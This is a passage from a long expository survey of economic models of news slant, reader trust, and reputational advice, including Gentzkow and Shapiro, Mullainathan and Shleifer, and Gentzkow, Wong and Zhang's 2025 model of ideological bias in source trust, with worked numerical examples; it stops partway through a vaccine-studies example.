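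Competition can also lead to slant. A single outlet with equal numbers of both groups in its audience has to be honest, but if a second outlet opens, the audience can split and both outlets can start to slant. Proposition 3 does not rule this out, because in the two-audience version the outlets do not check each other's stories and each reader sees only one outlet.

Gentzkow and Shapiro credit the underlying point about priors and simple reports to the economist Wing Suen. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, starts from the observation that overturning a strong belief takes strong evidence. Someone who firmly favors one option gets little use from an adviser who gives only a bare recommendation and would recommend the alternative on weak evidence. She does better with an adviser who shares her outlook, because when he recommends the alternative, she knows the evidence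 must be strong.

In the earlier example of mixed evidence, the R reader expects 82% accuracy from an outlet that discounts weak evidence for L, slightly more than from a neutral outlet, but only 76% from one that discounts weak evidence for R.

Readers' opinions can move further apart even when each reader chooses the source that suits them. Suppose each group reads a like-minded summary of the same evidence. On about one story in six, the evidence is so evenly balanced that one outlet reports R and the other reports L. If both are normal outlets, the first group becomes surer of R and the second surer of L, each going from 70% to 87%. Suen concludes that advice chosen in this way tends to reinforce existing beliefs, which slows learning and can polarise opinion. If information is costly, the bias can last forever.

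### Readers who dislike contradiction

How competition affects slant depends on why outlets slant. In their survey, Gentzkow and colleagues consider owners who want to push readers towards a political choice. If readers want accurate news, they go to whichever outlet slants least, so each owner has to slant less than the other until neither slants at all. This happens even if both owners have the same politics. The result doesn't hold if readers want slant, which is the case Mullainathan and Shleifer study.

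Their example is a government release showing that unemployment has risen from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate without the old one and quotes an economist who blames the administration. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", says that unemployment has inched up by 0.2 points without giving its level, and quotes a strategist who recommends buying shares. Both stories are accurate but incomplete, and each would please a different reader.

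In the model, the newspaper receives data d about the state of the economy, adds slant s and publishes the news n = d + s. A reader who believes that the economy stands at b, and who pays a price P for the paper, has utility

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the basic value of reading the news, χ is how much she dislikes slant, and φ is how much she dislikes contradiction. If φ is zero, she is a rational reader who wants only information, and newspapers do not slant. A monopoly then charges her ū and two competing papers charge nothing, but the content is the same in both cases.

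If φ is above zero, the slant she likes best balances the two dislikes:

s = [φ / (χ + φ)] × (b − d)

The published news is then a weighted average of the data and her belief, and it falls halfway between the two if she cares equally about slant and contradiction. The newspaper announces its editorial policy in advance and keeps to it, so she knows what she is buying. A believable promise of honesty would let the outlet raise its price in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, but here it would drive readers away.

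When all readers share the same belief, a monopoly gives them exactly this slant and charges as much as they will pay. Adding a second newspaper lowers the price to zero but does not change the slant. Neither paper can win readers by being more accurate, because readers would enjoy it less. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect such news wherever a country's readers largely agree, as they may about a foreign power or the prosecution of an unpopular group.

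When readers' beliefs differ, competition can push newspapers to positions more extreme than any reader's. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and φ and χ both equal 1. A monopoly slants towards the middle, at 0, as long as readers are close enough together for it to be worth serving them all. Two competing newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5.

They do this to avoid a price war. When two newspapers are alike, a small price cut wins many readers from the other, so prices fall. When they are far apart, few readers will switch to save money. The next table shows what the left-hand paper earns from different positions while its rival aims at 1.5 and both adjust their prices:

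| Left-hand paper aims at | Its price | Its share of readers | Its revenue per reader in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 63% | 1.17 |
| −1 | 2.71 | 54% | 1.47 |
| −1.5 | 3.00 | 50% | 1.50 |
| −2 | 3.21 | 46% | 1.47 |

A paper that moves towards the centre attracts more readers, but the lower price outweighs the gain. If the data have a variance of 1, the average squared slant that readers encounter is 0.25 under the monopoly and 0.81 with two papers.

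A paper can aim beyond its readers' views without publishing news more extreme than those views, because what it publishes also depends on the data. In this example, the right-hand paper's news averages 0.75, below the most extreme reader's position of 1. It would average more than 1 only if readers minded contradiction more than twice as much as slant. The incentive to aim beyond readers depends on outlets competing on price. If both papers were free and funded by advertising, only their share of readers would matter, and each would gain by moving towards the centre.

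Someone who reads both papers learns more when readers are divided than when they agree. Mullainathan and Shleifer call her the conscientious reader and assume that papers slant by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. If one paper omits the bad news and the other omits the good, she can put the whole story together. In their example, the Lewinsky affair, the left-wing press dug up everything that might excuse President Clinton and the right-wing press dug up everything that might condemn him. Where all readers agree, both papers omit the same facts, and she learns nothing from reading the second.

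Even in a divided market, someone who reads both papers cannot always recover all the facts. When the data are more extreme than both papers' targets, both tone them down in the same direction. She also misses any fact that neither paper reports. Most readers in the model see only one paper, and competition has made the news worse for them.

Mullainathan and Shleifer apply this to proposals to bring more Western news to the Arab world. They warn that the people who would watch it already sympathise with it, and that Al Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme. On Gentzkow and Shapiro's account, a new independent channel could help even Al Jazeera's viewers, if they heard and believed its corrections.

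The taste account has several strengths. It rests on psychological research, cited by Mullainathan and Shleifer, showing that people seek out and better remember information that fits their beliefs. It explains why an outlet can be openly partisan and keep its audience, which is harder to explain if outlets slant in order to look accurate. It also fits a fact that troubled Mullainathan, who remarks in *Another View of News Bias as Selling Point* that twenty years of growing competition among news sources had brought more talk of bias. If bias were a product defect, competition should have reduced it. However, more talk of bias need not mean more bias, and a divided market in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model could produce the same complaints.

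The main weakness of the taste account is that it assumes much of what it sets out to explain. Newspapers in the model supply slant because readers like it, but the model doesn't explain why readers like it or why they would like it more on some subjects than on others. Its readers also never revise their opinion of a newspaper.

### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts fit a reader who buys a like-minded newspaper, but they part company over what happens when something changes:

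| What happens | If readers infer accuracy from agreement | If readers have a taste for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A reader learns exactly how accurate a source is | Its agreement with her no longer raises her opinion of it | She still prefers it to agree with her |
| She can choose between a full, honest report and one that misstates the facts in her favour | She chooses the honest one | She chooses some slant |
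| The truth comes out and she was wrong | She thinks better of the source that contradicted her | She may grant that it was right, but enjoyed it no more |
| Readers become able to check a subject quickly | Slant falls and then disappears | Slant stays, unless it becomes more costly |
| An independent rival enters a market where readers agree | Slant falls | Only the price falls |
| An independent rival enters a divided market | Outlets may slant, but no more than each would alone with its own readers | Outlets move apart, aiming beyond their readers |
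| One company buys both outlets | Slant rises if the outlets had been exposing each other's errors | Slant stays the same, or falls if readers are divided |

The last row follows from a remark by Mullainathan and Shleifer. An owner of two newspapers doesn't have to avoid a price war between them, so it would slant each paper only enough to match its readers' tastes.

Several of these tests do not cleanly separate the two accounts. Mullainathan and Shleifer say that the cost of slanting could also fall on the newspaper, through its reputation. If that cost is higher on subjects that readers can check, the taste account also predicts less slant there. Weather forecasts raise another problem. Readers learn the truth within a day, but they also use the forecast to plan, so even those who enjoy hearing of sunshine may want an accurate one. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore also look at sports predictions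 in newspapers, since fans care strongly about their team, lose little if the prediction is wrong, and learn the result almost at once. The taste account predicts that columnists will favour the local team, while the reputation account predicts that they will not.

Suen's argument gives even a reader who wants only accuracy a reason to prefer a like-minded summary, so choosing a like-minded source over an honest one does not by itself show taste. To detect taste, an experimenter has to offer reports that leave nothing out, or tell people how often each source is right when R is true and how often when L is true. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a source that is right 80% of the time may be right much more often in one case than in the other, and the reader's prior determines which case matters to her.

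## Long-run trust when readers check sources against their own biased reasoning

Gentzkow and Shapiro give the reader a prior opinion without explaining where it came from, and their game ends once she has judged the report. If she and a neighbour with the opposite opinion kept reading for twenty years, the model doesn't explain why they would still disagree about which newspapers are good. Yet people went on arguing about evolution, vaccination and global warming long after scientists had reached a consensus.

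Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, call the 2006 model "essentially static" and build one that runs over many issues. Readers in the new model never learn the truth about any issue, so they compare each source's reports with their own conclusions and come to trust the sources that match. A reader whose own reasoning leans slightly to one side can end up trusting a partisan source more than a better neutral one, and further reading does not correct the mistake.

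### Issues, sources and own reasoning

Each period brings a new issue, such as how well masks stop a disease from spreading or how much fraud there was in an election. The truth about each issue is a number, ω, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the election example, a positive ω means there was more fraud than one would have expected before hearing any evidence.

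Each issue also has a conservative position, which is a number r, and a liberal position, which is −r. On election fraud, r is positive because conservatives tend to say there was a lot of it. On masks, r is negative because they tend to say masks do little. Gentzkow and colleagues focus on the case where r is unrelated to the truth, so neither side is right more often over many issues.

Two correlations describe a source. Its accuracy, α, is the correlation between its reports and the truth. Its bias, β, is the correlation between its reports and the conservative position, so a left-wing source has a negative β. α² + β² cannot exceed 1, so a very biased source cannot also be very accurate.

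The reader has her own reasoning about each issue as well, with accuracy a and bias b. On election fraud, she might think about how hard it would be to cheat at the polling station she uses. With every quantity scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a source's report s and the result of her reasoning x are

s = αω + βr + random error

x = aω + br + random error

Her bias could come from selective memory or from wanting one side to be right. It could also come from honest experience. Gentzkow and colleagues give the example of someone who went to good public schools and so finds it easier to think of the benefits of teachers' unions than of their drawbacks.

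The central assumption is that she is certain b is zero. She knows her reasoning is often wrong, but she believes its errors favour neither side.

In each period she reads one source. She picks at random for an initial stretch, then settles on the source she trusts most, where *trust* means her long-run estimate of α. To form that estimate she has only the correlation between the source's reports and her own reasoning, which after many issues she knows precisely. It equals

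ρ = aα + bβ

The first term arises because both she and the source follow the truth to some extent, and the second because they may share a political leaning. Since she rules out the second term, she takes ρ to be aα and divides by a:

trust = ρ / a = α + bβ/a

If b really is zero, her trust is exactly right, however weak her reasoning, because random errors, unlike a bias, average out over many issues.

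### A small bias and three sources

Suppose a conservative reader has a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Reasoning on her own, she correctly judges whether the truth lies above or below expectation about 56% of the time. She lands on the conservative side about 53% of the time, a lean that few people would notice in themselves.

She can choose between a neutral source, a like-minded one and the like-minded source's mirror image on the left:

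| Source | Accuracy (α) | Bias (β) | Correlation with her reasoning (ρ) | Her trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Like-minded | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Mirror image | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The neutral source gets the direction right about 70% of the time, and each partisan source about 60%. The reader trusts the neutral source the right amount, but she rates the like-minded source higher and so reads that one instead. She thinks the source with the opposite bias is slightly worse than useless.

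This choice makes her estimates much less accurate. She estimates the truth by multiplying the source's report by her trust in the source, so she gives the report a weight of 0.65 when it deserves 0.30. Leaving aside her own weak reasoning, she expects an average squared error of about 0.58, but the actual figure is 1.03. It would have been 1 if she had read nothing and guessed the expected value every time.

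A liberal with the same accuracy and a bias of −0.1 will choose the mirror-image source. Gentzkow and colleagues measure disagreement, written D here, as a quarter of the average squared gap between the two people's estimates, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the sources' random errors are independent, D is about 0.30. It would be zero if both people read the neutral source. If they read nothing and relied on their own reasoning, their biases would add only 0.0004 to D. Nearly all the disagreement therefore comes from the sources they have learned to trust.

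If the accuracy of the conservative's reasoning doubles to 0.4 and its bias stays at 0.1, her trust in the like-minded source falls to 0.475. Her trust in the neutral source stays at 0.60, so she reads the neutral one. At this bias, she switches when the accuracy, a, reaches about 0.23.

Weak reasoning magnifies a small bias because it narrows the gap between good and bad sources. When a is 0.2, even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.2 with her reasoning, and a worthless one would have a correlation of zero. Her shared politics with the like-minded source add 0.07 to its correlation, more than a third of that range. Her trust in a source of pure propaganda, with no accuracy and a β of 1, would be b/a, or 0.5 in this case. That figure approaches 1 as a falls towards b.

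The effect also depends on her knowing how weak her reasoning is. If she wrongly thought its accuracy was 0.5, she would divide by 0.5 instead of 0.2, and her trust in the neutral and like-minded sources would be 0.24 and 0.26. She would believe little that anyone told her, and her politics would distort her view of the facts less. A person who thinks her own reasoning is weak is more vulnerable to this distortion, because she treats even faint agreement with her conclusions as strong evidence about a source.

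People do seem to have a weak grasp of political facts. Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, asked people to tell true political news stories from fake ones. About 47% confidently chose the true story, 3% confidently chose the fake one, and half were unsure. They could draw on news they had already seen, so they would presumably have done worse by reasoning alone.

### How neutral sources come to look hostile

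Most people know which position each side usually takes. If the conservative reader knows r on each issue, she can compare it with her reasoning too, and she finds a correlation of 0.1. Because she has ruled out bias, she concludes that the conservative position tends to be true. Her estimate of the correlation between r and the truth, which Gentzkow and colleagues call her ideology, is b/a, or 0.5. In effect, she believes conservatives are right on two issues in three, when they are right on about half.

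This explains where the reader's prior comes from, which the 2006 model did not. Suppose the conservative position on a new issue is one standard deviation above expectation. Before the reader has thought about the issue or read anything about it, she is about 72% sure that the truth is also above expectation.

Her ideology also distorts how she sees each source's bias. She thinks an accurate source would lean conservative, because she thinks the facts do. The neutral source does not lean at all, so she concludes that it is biased to the left and estimates its bias at −0.35. The like-minded source has a bias of 0.70, but she estimates it at only 0.43. A liberal reader makes the opposite mistakes and thinks the neutral source leans to the right.

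In an experiment on news ratings, summarised in the Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?*, the people who most distrusted the news media tended to be the most biased raters. The model would predict this, but so would the simpler explanation that people who already dislike the media rate its articles lower.

### Overconfidence

A reader may not know how accurate her own reasoning is, and if she has to estimate that too, bias can make her overconfident. Suppose a perfectly accurate neutral source exists. Her reasoning has a correlation of 0.2 with its reports and a separate correlation of 0.1 with the conservative position. If the source were perfect and she were unbiased, the second link could not exist. She never doubts that she is unbiased, so she decides that the source is missing some truth that conservatives have grasped, and that her reasoning has picked up both parts.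 She then puts her own accuracy at no less than

√(a² + b²) = √(0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.224

which is above the true 0.2. Her trust in the perfect source is at most 0.2/0.224, or 0.89.

Poorer sources need not have this effect, because their errors allow the conservative position to explain part of the truth. In this example, a neutral source makes her overconfident only if it is more than about 0.87 accurate. In the model, good journalism can make a biased reader surer of herself, but her data never force her to underrate her own accuracy.

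Gentzkow and colleagues work out the long-run result for a reader who never considers her accuracy to be higher than √(a² + b²) and who can choose from a wide range of sources. The source she trusts most has no random error, an accuracy of a/√(a² + b²) and a bias of b/√(a² + b²). Her trust in it is 1, so she takes every report as the plain truth. A liberal does the same with the opposite source, and the disagreement between them is

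D = b² / (a² + b²)

Here D is zero if their estimates always agree, 1/2 if the estimates are unrelated, and 1 if they are always opposite. With b at 0.1, it depends on the accuracy of their reasoning as follows:

| Accuracy of own reasoning (a) | Accuracy of the favourite source | Bias of the favourite source, in size | Disagreement (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
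| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Everyone in this table has access to a perfectly accurate source and turns it down.

In an appendix, Gentzkow and colleagues describe what happens in politics when both people assume that everyone, including their opponents, reasons without bias. The liberal infers a hidden motive when the conservative makes a decision that looks wrong to her, because she thinks they both see the same facts and so rules out an honest disagreement about them. The conservative draws the same conclusion about her, and each will spend resources to keep the other out of power, even though both want the same thing.

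### When reading both sides helps

Reading sources from the other side is often proposed as a remedy for political division, and many people already do it. On NewsLens, a news platform built for research, Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) found that a partisan who opened 100 articles would choose, on average, 36 from sympathetic sources, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from adversarial ones, even when the source names were visible. If disagreement came only from people shutting out the other side, such mixed reading should have reduced it substantially.

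In the 2025 model, a person who reads every source still decides how much weight to give each one by comparing it with her own reasoning. When the conservative and the liberal from the earlier example each read only a favourite source, their disagreement, D, is 0.30. If both read all three sources on every issue, D falls to about 0.18, because the neutral source has some influence on them. But if their reasoning has an accuracy of 0.4, both would choose the neutral source when reading only one. Reading all three then raises D from zero to about 0.04, because each gives some weight to a partisan source.

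Proposition 8 gives the general pattern for a market with three sources that have no random error and whose biases are β, 0 and −β. It uses two angles. One, φ_b, has the tangent b/a, and the other, φ_β, has the sine β. Wide reading increases disagreement if φ_b is less than half of φ_β, and reduces it if φ_b lies between half of φ_β and the whole of it. The proof also covers larger values of φ_b, for which wide reading increases disagreement again. For readers with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the results are:

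| Bias of the partisan sources | D if each person reads one source | D if everyone reads all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |

The last column never changes because a person with several good sources can combine them into the source she would have liked best. When the partisan sources have a bias of 0.7, the conservative can do this by weighting the like-minded source by 0.64 and the neutral one by 0.44. Wide reading helps her because this combination tones down what she would otherwise have read.

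When the partisan sources have a bias of 0.9, they are too extreme even for her, so she would choose the neutral one if she could read only one. If she can read all three, she mixes in some of the partisan source. When the bias is 0.3, the like-minded source is milder than she would like. She sees what it adds by comparing it with the others, and she exaggerates the difference.

Gentzkow and colleagues show that people reach the same long-run estimates even when they read a very large number of imperfect sources with varied biases. This result depends on people weighting each source as their own reasoning implies. Someone who instead simply averaged what she read from both sides would cancel out much of the bias.

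### One outlet or free entry

Gentzkow and colleagues then let outlets choose their own accuracy and bias, subject to α² + β² = 1. Readers may be conservative, liberal or unbiased, with equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, and each reads only the outlet she trusts most. An outlet earns more when it has more readers and when those readers trust it more, for instance because trusting readers spend longer on its pages and see more advertising.

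A single outlet chooses perfect accuracy and no bias (Proposition 9). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, conservatives and liberals both trust it at 0.89. If it moved right to the conservatives' favourite position, a bias of 0.45, their trust would rise to 1, but liberals' trust would drop to 0.60 and unbiased readers' from 1 to 0.89. The conservatives' gain is much smaller than the other readers' losses. When the outlet is unbiased, conservatives and liberals both read it and give it the same weight, so D is zero, although both still trust it less than they should.

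The result holds approximately if one group is slightly larger. It would fail in a country where everyone leaned the same way, since the outlet would do best by taking their favourite position. People there would agree with one another and share mistakes.

Under free entry, if starting an outlet is cheap enough and many firms are ready to do so, every outlet ends up at the neutral position, the conservatives' favourite position or the liberals' favourite position, with at least one outlet at each (Proposition 10). A newcomer at the conservatives' favourite position takes every conservative from the neutral outlet, because they trust the newcomer completely. The two groups stop reading the same news, and in this example D rises from zero to 0.20. If b is at least as large as a, D rises to 1/2 or more.

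In the 2006 paper, independent rivals reduce slant because readers accept their corrections as true. In the 2025 model, each reader checks a rival's correction against her own reasoning, as she does any other report, and no outlet can settle a dispute.

Even in the divided market of the 2006 model, a reader who found an honest outlet would prefer it. But the conservative reader in the 2025 model thinks her favourite outlet is already honest and the honest one leans left.

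Mullainathan and Shleifer's model also produces one outlet in the middle and competitors on either side, though its competitors take positions more extreme than their readers' own. Here the pattern arises among readers who want only accuracy, and an observer would have trouble telling the two markets apart.

This also complicates one of the tests meant to separate the two motives. A reader who chooses a slanted report over an honest one may prefer to have her views confirmed, or she may have misjudged which report is honest. An experimenter can tell her how accurate each source is, but this separates the two explanations only if she believes the experimenter.

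### How much depends on the assumptions

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the reader is certain her reasoning is unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological research in which people readily see bias in others but overlook or underestimate it in themselves. They also prove that their main results on trust still hold if the reader admits to a small enough amount of bias.

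In the three-source example, that limit matters. Suppose the conservative knows the usual party positions and accepts that her reasoning has a bias of 0.05, half the true figure. Her trust becomes about 0.64 in the neutral source and about 0.50 in the like-minded one, so she makes the better choice and picks the neutral source, even though she underestimates her bias.

Gentzkow and colleagues show, however, that a person can never learn which sources are accurate unless she already trusts some yardstick to check them against. Without one, any source might be perfectly right, worthless or the exact reverse of the truth, and its reports would look the same to her. The mathematics is the same whether the yardstick is her own reasoning, her mother, the Bible, scientists or a newspaper she has always believed. People who share a yardstick will share its errors and agree about which sources to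 trust, which may be why Gentzkow and colleagues suggest giving more prominence to sources that both sides already trust. They also suggest reducing the bias in people's reasoning through scientific literacy.

The model also assumes that the reader can never verify a report. If the truth came out on even a small, fixed share of issues, the reader could check each source's reports against it and would eventually learn how accurate the source was on those issues. About fifty or sixty verified reports from each source would usually be enough to tell an accuracy of 0.6 from one of 0.3.

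But an outlet's good record on stories that readers can check may not carry over to stories they can't, where the 2006 model predicts more slant. For example, a reader who trusted an outlet's reports on a distant war because its weather forecasts were accurate would be making a new mistake.

The formula for trust describes what the reader believes after an unlimited number of issues, and she would approach that belief slowly. After 100 reports from one source, chance alone would typically move the measured correlation by about 0.1. She divides the correlation by 0.2 to estimate the source's accuracy, so her estimate would be off by about 0.5. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 2,500 reports. She could tell the like-minded source from its mirror image after several hundred reports from each, but she would need tens of thousands to rank the like-minded source reliably above the neutral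 one.

Simulations by Gentzkow and colleagues support this. Trust settles quickly when a and b are both 1/2 and more slowly when both are 1/5. Weak reasoning makes the distortion large but also delays it. Within a lifetime of reading, two unbiased people could come to trust different sources by luck, and their differences would look much like ideology. The model is therefore more convincing about why people reject sources from the other side than about why they abandon a good neutral source for a slightly better match.

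Readers in the 2025 model do not consider why outlets report as they do. Gentzkow and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is a behavioural assumption. The 2006 model makes the opposite assumption, that readers know the rate of slant, which is hardly more realistic.

After free entry, the conservative reader sees her favourite outlet as unbiased, the neutral one as leaning left by 0.45 and the liberals' favourite as leaning left by 0.80. She therefore sees left-wing slant but no right-wing slant, although conservatives are as numerous as liberals and outlets have just as much reason to please them. If she thought about the outlets' motives, she might ask why none of them seemed to flatter conservatives, and might suspect that her own favourite did.

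## Other models in which agreement is taken for competence

A newspaper can gain by agreeing with readers who have no way to check its stories. Workers can gain in the same way by agreeing with a manager, managers by agreeing with shareholders, and forecasters by agreeing with clients. In the 1990s economists built models of such advisers, and in some of them the adviser has a reason to agree even without caring about reputation. Other models leave out the adviser's motives and explain why people who see the same evidence still disagree about the facts and about whom to believe.

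### Workers who report what the manager thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies firms that have no objective measure of a worker's performance. *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the set-up. A manager needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for part of a design. A worker can investigate, and his finding will be more accurate the harder he works. The manager has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever know more than the two of them, she can reward good work only by paying him more the closer his report is to her estimate.

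Suppose a manager and a worker each estimate how many weeks a project will take, and neither starts with an opinion. The error in her estimate has a standard deviation of 4 weeks. The error in his has a standard deviation of 2 weeks if he studies the project carefully and 6 if he studies it carelessly. If he reports his estimate honestly, the average squared gap between their estimates is 4 + 16 = 20 after a careful study and 36 + 16 = 52 after a careless one. Agreement with her estimate is therefore evidence of effort, so it makes sense for her to pay him for agreeing.

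The trouble starts when he can guess what she thinks. Say his careful study points to 20 weeks, but a remark of hers suggests that her own estimate is 14. Such hints typically miss her estimate by 2 weeks. He now has two clues to the number that determines his pay:

- His study suggests that her estimate is near 20, with an expected squared error of 20.
- Her remark suggests that it is near 14, with an expected squared error of 4.

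The remark is five times as precise, so he gives it five times the weight and reports (20 + 5 × 14) / 6 = 15 weeks, although he believes the project will take about 20.

The manager may know that the worker does this and try to work backwards to his finding. But she can only estimate how he read her remark, and undoing his calculation multiplies the error in that estimate by five. Combining his report with her own estimate leaves her with a typical error of 3.7 weeks, compared with 1.8 weeks if his report were honest and 4 weeks if she had no worker.

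Hints also weaken the reward for effort. Careful study reduces the average squared gap from 52 to 20 without a hint, but only from 3.7 to 3.3 with one. The same bonus therefore gives a worker who has a hint about one eighty-fourth as much incentive to work as it would without the hint.

Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep its workers honest. In the example, a worker on a flat wage has no reason to make an effort or to flatter the manager. The resulting report is careless but honest, and it leaves the manager with a typical error of 3.3 weeks, compared with 3.7 under incentive pay. Prendergast also finds that conformity tends to concentrate decisions at the top.

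Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a firm doesn't have to choose between effort and honesty, because a well-designed contract can secure both. In the example, the firm could ask the worker for two numbers, his own finding and his guess at the manager's estimate, and pay him according to how close the weighted mix comes to her estimate. The honest answers, 20 and 14, would then earn him as much as any other pair, and she would learn his finding. But 15 and 15 would earn him the same, so this contract removes his reason to lie without giving him a reason to be honest.

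### Managers who choose what the market favours

*When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) models managers who know more than the stock market about which investment is better, but care about the current share price. The market sees the manager's choice and sets the price before anyone knows how the investment will turn out. The price reflects the market's assessment of the investment, not of the manager's ability.

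In the bypass example, the market is 70% sure that project R is better than project L, and a manager's evidence is right 80% of the time. If the market expects managers to follow their evidence, it gives a company that picks R a 90% chance of success and one that picks L a 63% chance. A manager with evidence for L therefore picks R. Even when the market realizes that every manager picks R regardless of the evidence, it gives a company that picks R a 70% chance, which is still above 63%. So every manager picks R and 70% of them succeed, though 80% would if they followed their evidence.

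Better evidence helps only partly. Even when their evidence is right 90% of the time, managers who find that L is better still pick R about 53% of the time, compared with 12% for an equally accurate normal outlet in the 2006 model. Managers lack the restraint that readers' suspicion of agreement places on the outlet, because all that matters to the market is whether the project will work.

Adding companies may not help either. Brandenburger and Polak show that the market's prejudice can prevail however many informed firms face a similar decision. When firms choose one after another and the first cares only about profit, it follows its own evidence, and later firms can learn from its choice. But if the first firm cares about its share price, it picks R whatever it knows, so the second firm and the market learn nothing. They conclude that the concern for share prices wastes more information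 than ordinary herding among profit-seeking firms.

### Experts who cannot tell all they know

In both of these models the truth comes out too late to affect the adviser's pay. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) assumes that it always comes out in time. An expert who doesn't know her own ability receives evidence and makes a statement. An evaluator then learns the truth, compares it with the statement and revises his opinion of her ability. "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make.

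If the evidence can only favor L or R, she is honest as long as the shared prior is weaker than her average accuracy. In the bypass example, a source of unknown quality is right 86% of the time on average (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8), so she is honest when the prior is 70%. If the prior were 90%, she would still think R was 59% likely after seeing evidence for L. She would then say R to improve her chance of being right, and in equilibrium her statements would carry no information.

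Real evidence usually comes in degrees, which gives sources an incentive to misreport it even when priors are moderate. Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, but a forecaster's research points to 4%. She considers the two equally reliable, so her best estimate is 3%. Her evaluator will judge her research by how close her reported finding comes to the actual figure. If he takes her reports at face value, she does best to claim that her research pointed to 3%. If he learns to read a claim of 3% as a finding of 4%, she will claim 2.5% so that he reads it as 3%, and so on. However he reads precise claims, she has no incentive to report her finding exactly.

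Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is possible only for special combinations of priors and payoffs, such as when there is no prior expectation to lean towards. In a standard case with bell-curve distributions, the expert can credibly say only whether growth will be above or below 2%. In *Professional Advice* (1999), they write that experts can convey the direction of their information but not its intensity. If the errors in the growth example follow bell curves, the expert's full finding would remove half of the evaluator's uncertainty, measured by variance, while the direction alone removes about 32%.

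An expert who knows her own ability may instead exaggerate her estimate. More capable experts tend to hold more extreme views, so if the evaluator expects her to state her final estimate, she can look more capable by stating a more extreme one.

This limits what verification can achieve. In the 2006 news model, an outlet whose stories readers always check reports honestly, but it can choose between only two reports. Ottaviani and Sørensen regard full honesty in such models as a by-product of that simplification. A newspaper whose forecasts readers always check may still tell them only which side the evidence favours, not how strongly.

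Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory with evaluators who saw both the report and the truth. As predicted, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, though some of their behaviour didn't fit the standard theory.

In the 2006 model, a stronger prior always means at least as much slant. But Vong (2025), in *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, finds that a decision-maker will rely on prior information alone, ignoring an adviser who wants to look informed, only when that information is of middling quality. When the prior information is very good, the advice can be good too.

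*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) considers an expert who can recommend a safe option or a risky one. Caution can protect her reputation because, by assumption, it does not change when nobody observes a success or failure. The trusting reader in the bypass example does not fit this assumption.

### When the listener picks between two speakers

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that having several experts doesn't by itself change these incentives. If the experts have independent evidence, each behaves as they would alone, even if they care about how they compare with one another. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) reaches a different result by letting the listener choose between two speakers. One knows the truth and the other, called the quack, knows nothing. The listener doesn't know which is which, and each speaker wants only to be the one she picks.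 The paper applies the model to competing media and, mainly, to AI chatbots.

The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener has a hunch that is never off by more than a known margin, say 0.5. She rejects any claim further than that from her hunch. This rules out the quack about 58% of the time. Otherwise both claims fall within the margin, and each speaker is equally likely to be the expert.

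The quack's behavior depends on how she breaks those ties. Suppose she tosses a coin. A claim of 0 survives half the time, because her hunches are rarely far from the middle, while a claim of 1 survives a quarter of the time. The quack would be picked 25% of the time if he claimed 0 and 12.5% of the time if he claimed 1, so he says something moderate. This is the familiar incentive to say what the listener finds plausible.

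Now suppose she favours the more extreme claim in a tie, meaning the one farther from the middle. She can do this in a way that gives the quack about a 21% chance of being picked whatever he says. He then has no reason to prefer moderate claims, and the expert's best strategy is to tell the truth. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of choosing between the speakers identifies the expert more often. In this example she picks the expert 79% of the time.

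The result depends on the listener having a particular habit for breaking ties, and she has no particular reason to adopt it. In a tie both speakers look equally good to her, so she loses nothing at that moment by tossing a coin or by picking the claim that sounds more familiar. Either would bring the pandering back. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which both speakers talk nonsense and she picks at random.

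Initial reputation matters here, although it made no difference to slant in the bypass example. If the listener thinks one speaker has a 60% chance of being the expert, but that speaker is actually the quack, he keeps his claims within the middle two-thirds of the range. If the quack is the less trusted speaker, he still uses the whole range.

### Learners who read the same evidence differently

The models of learners leave out the adviser's motives. According to a result in statistics, two people who see the same endless stream of evidence, and know how it relates to the truth, will end up agreeing however different their priors were. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines what happens if they are slightly unsure of that relationship.

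Suppose two people, Ann and Beth, follow studies of whether a vaccine is safe. Ann initially thinks the probability that it is safe is one-third, and Beth thinks it is two-thirds. If the vaccine is safe, Ann expects 76% of studies to find no harm and Beth expects 74%. If it is unsafe, Ann expects 24% to find no harm and Beth expects 26%. Each is 99% sure that her figure is right to within half a percentage point. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the studies are uninformative and all percentages are equally likely.

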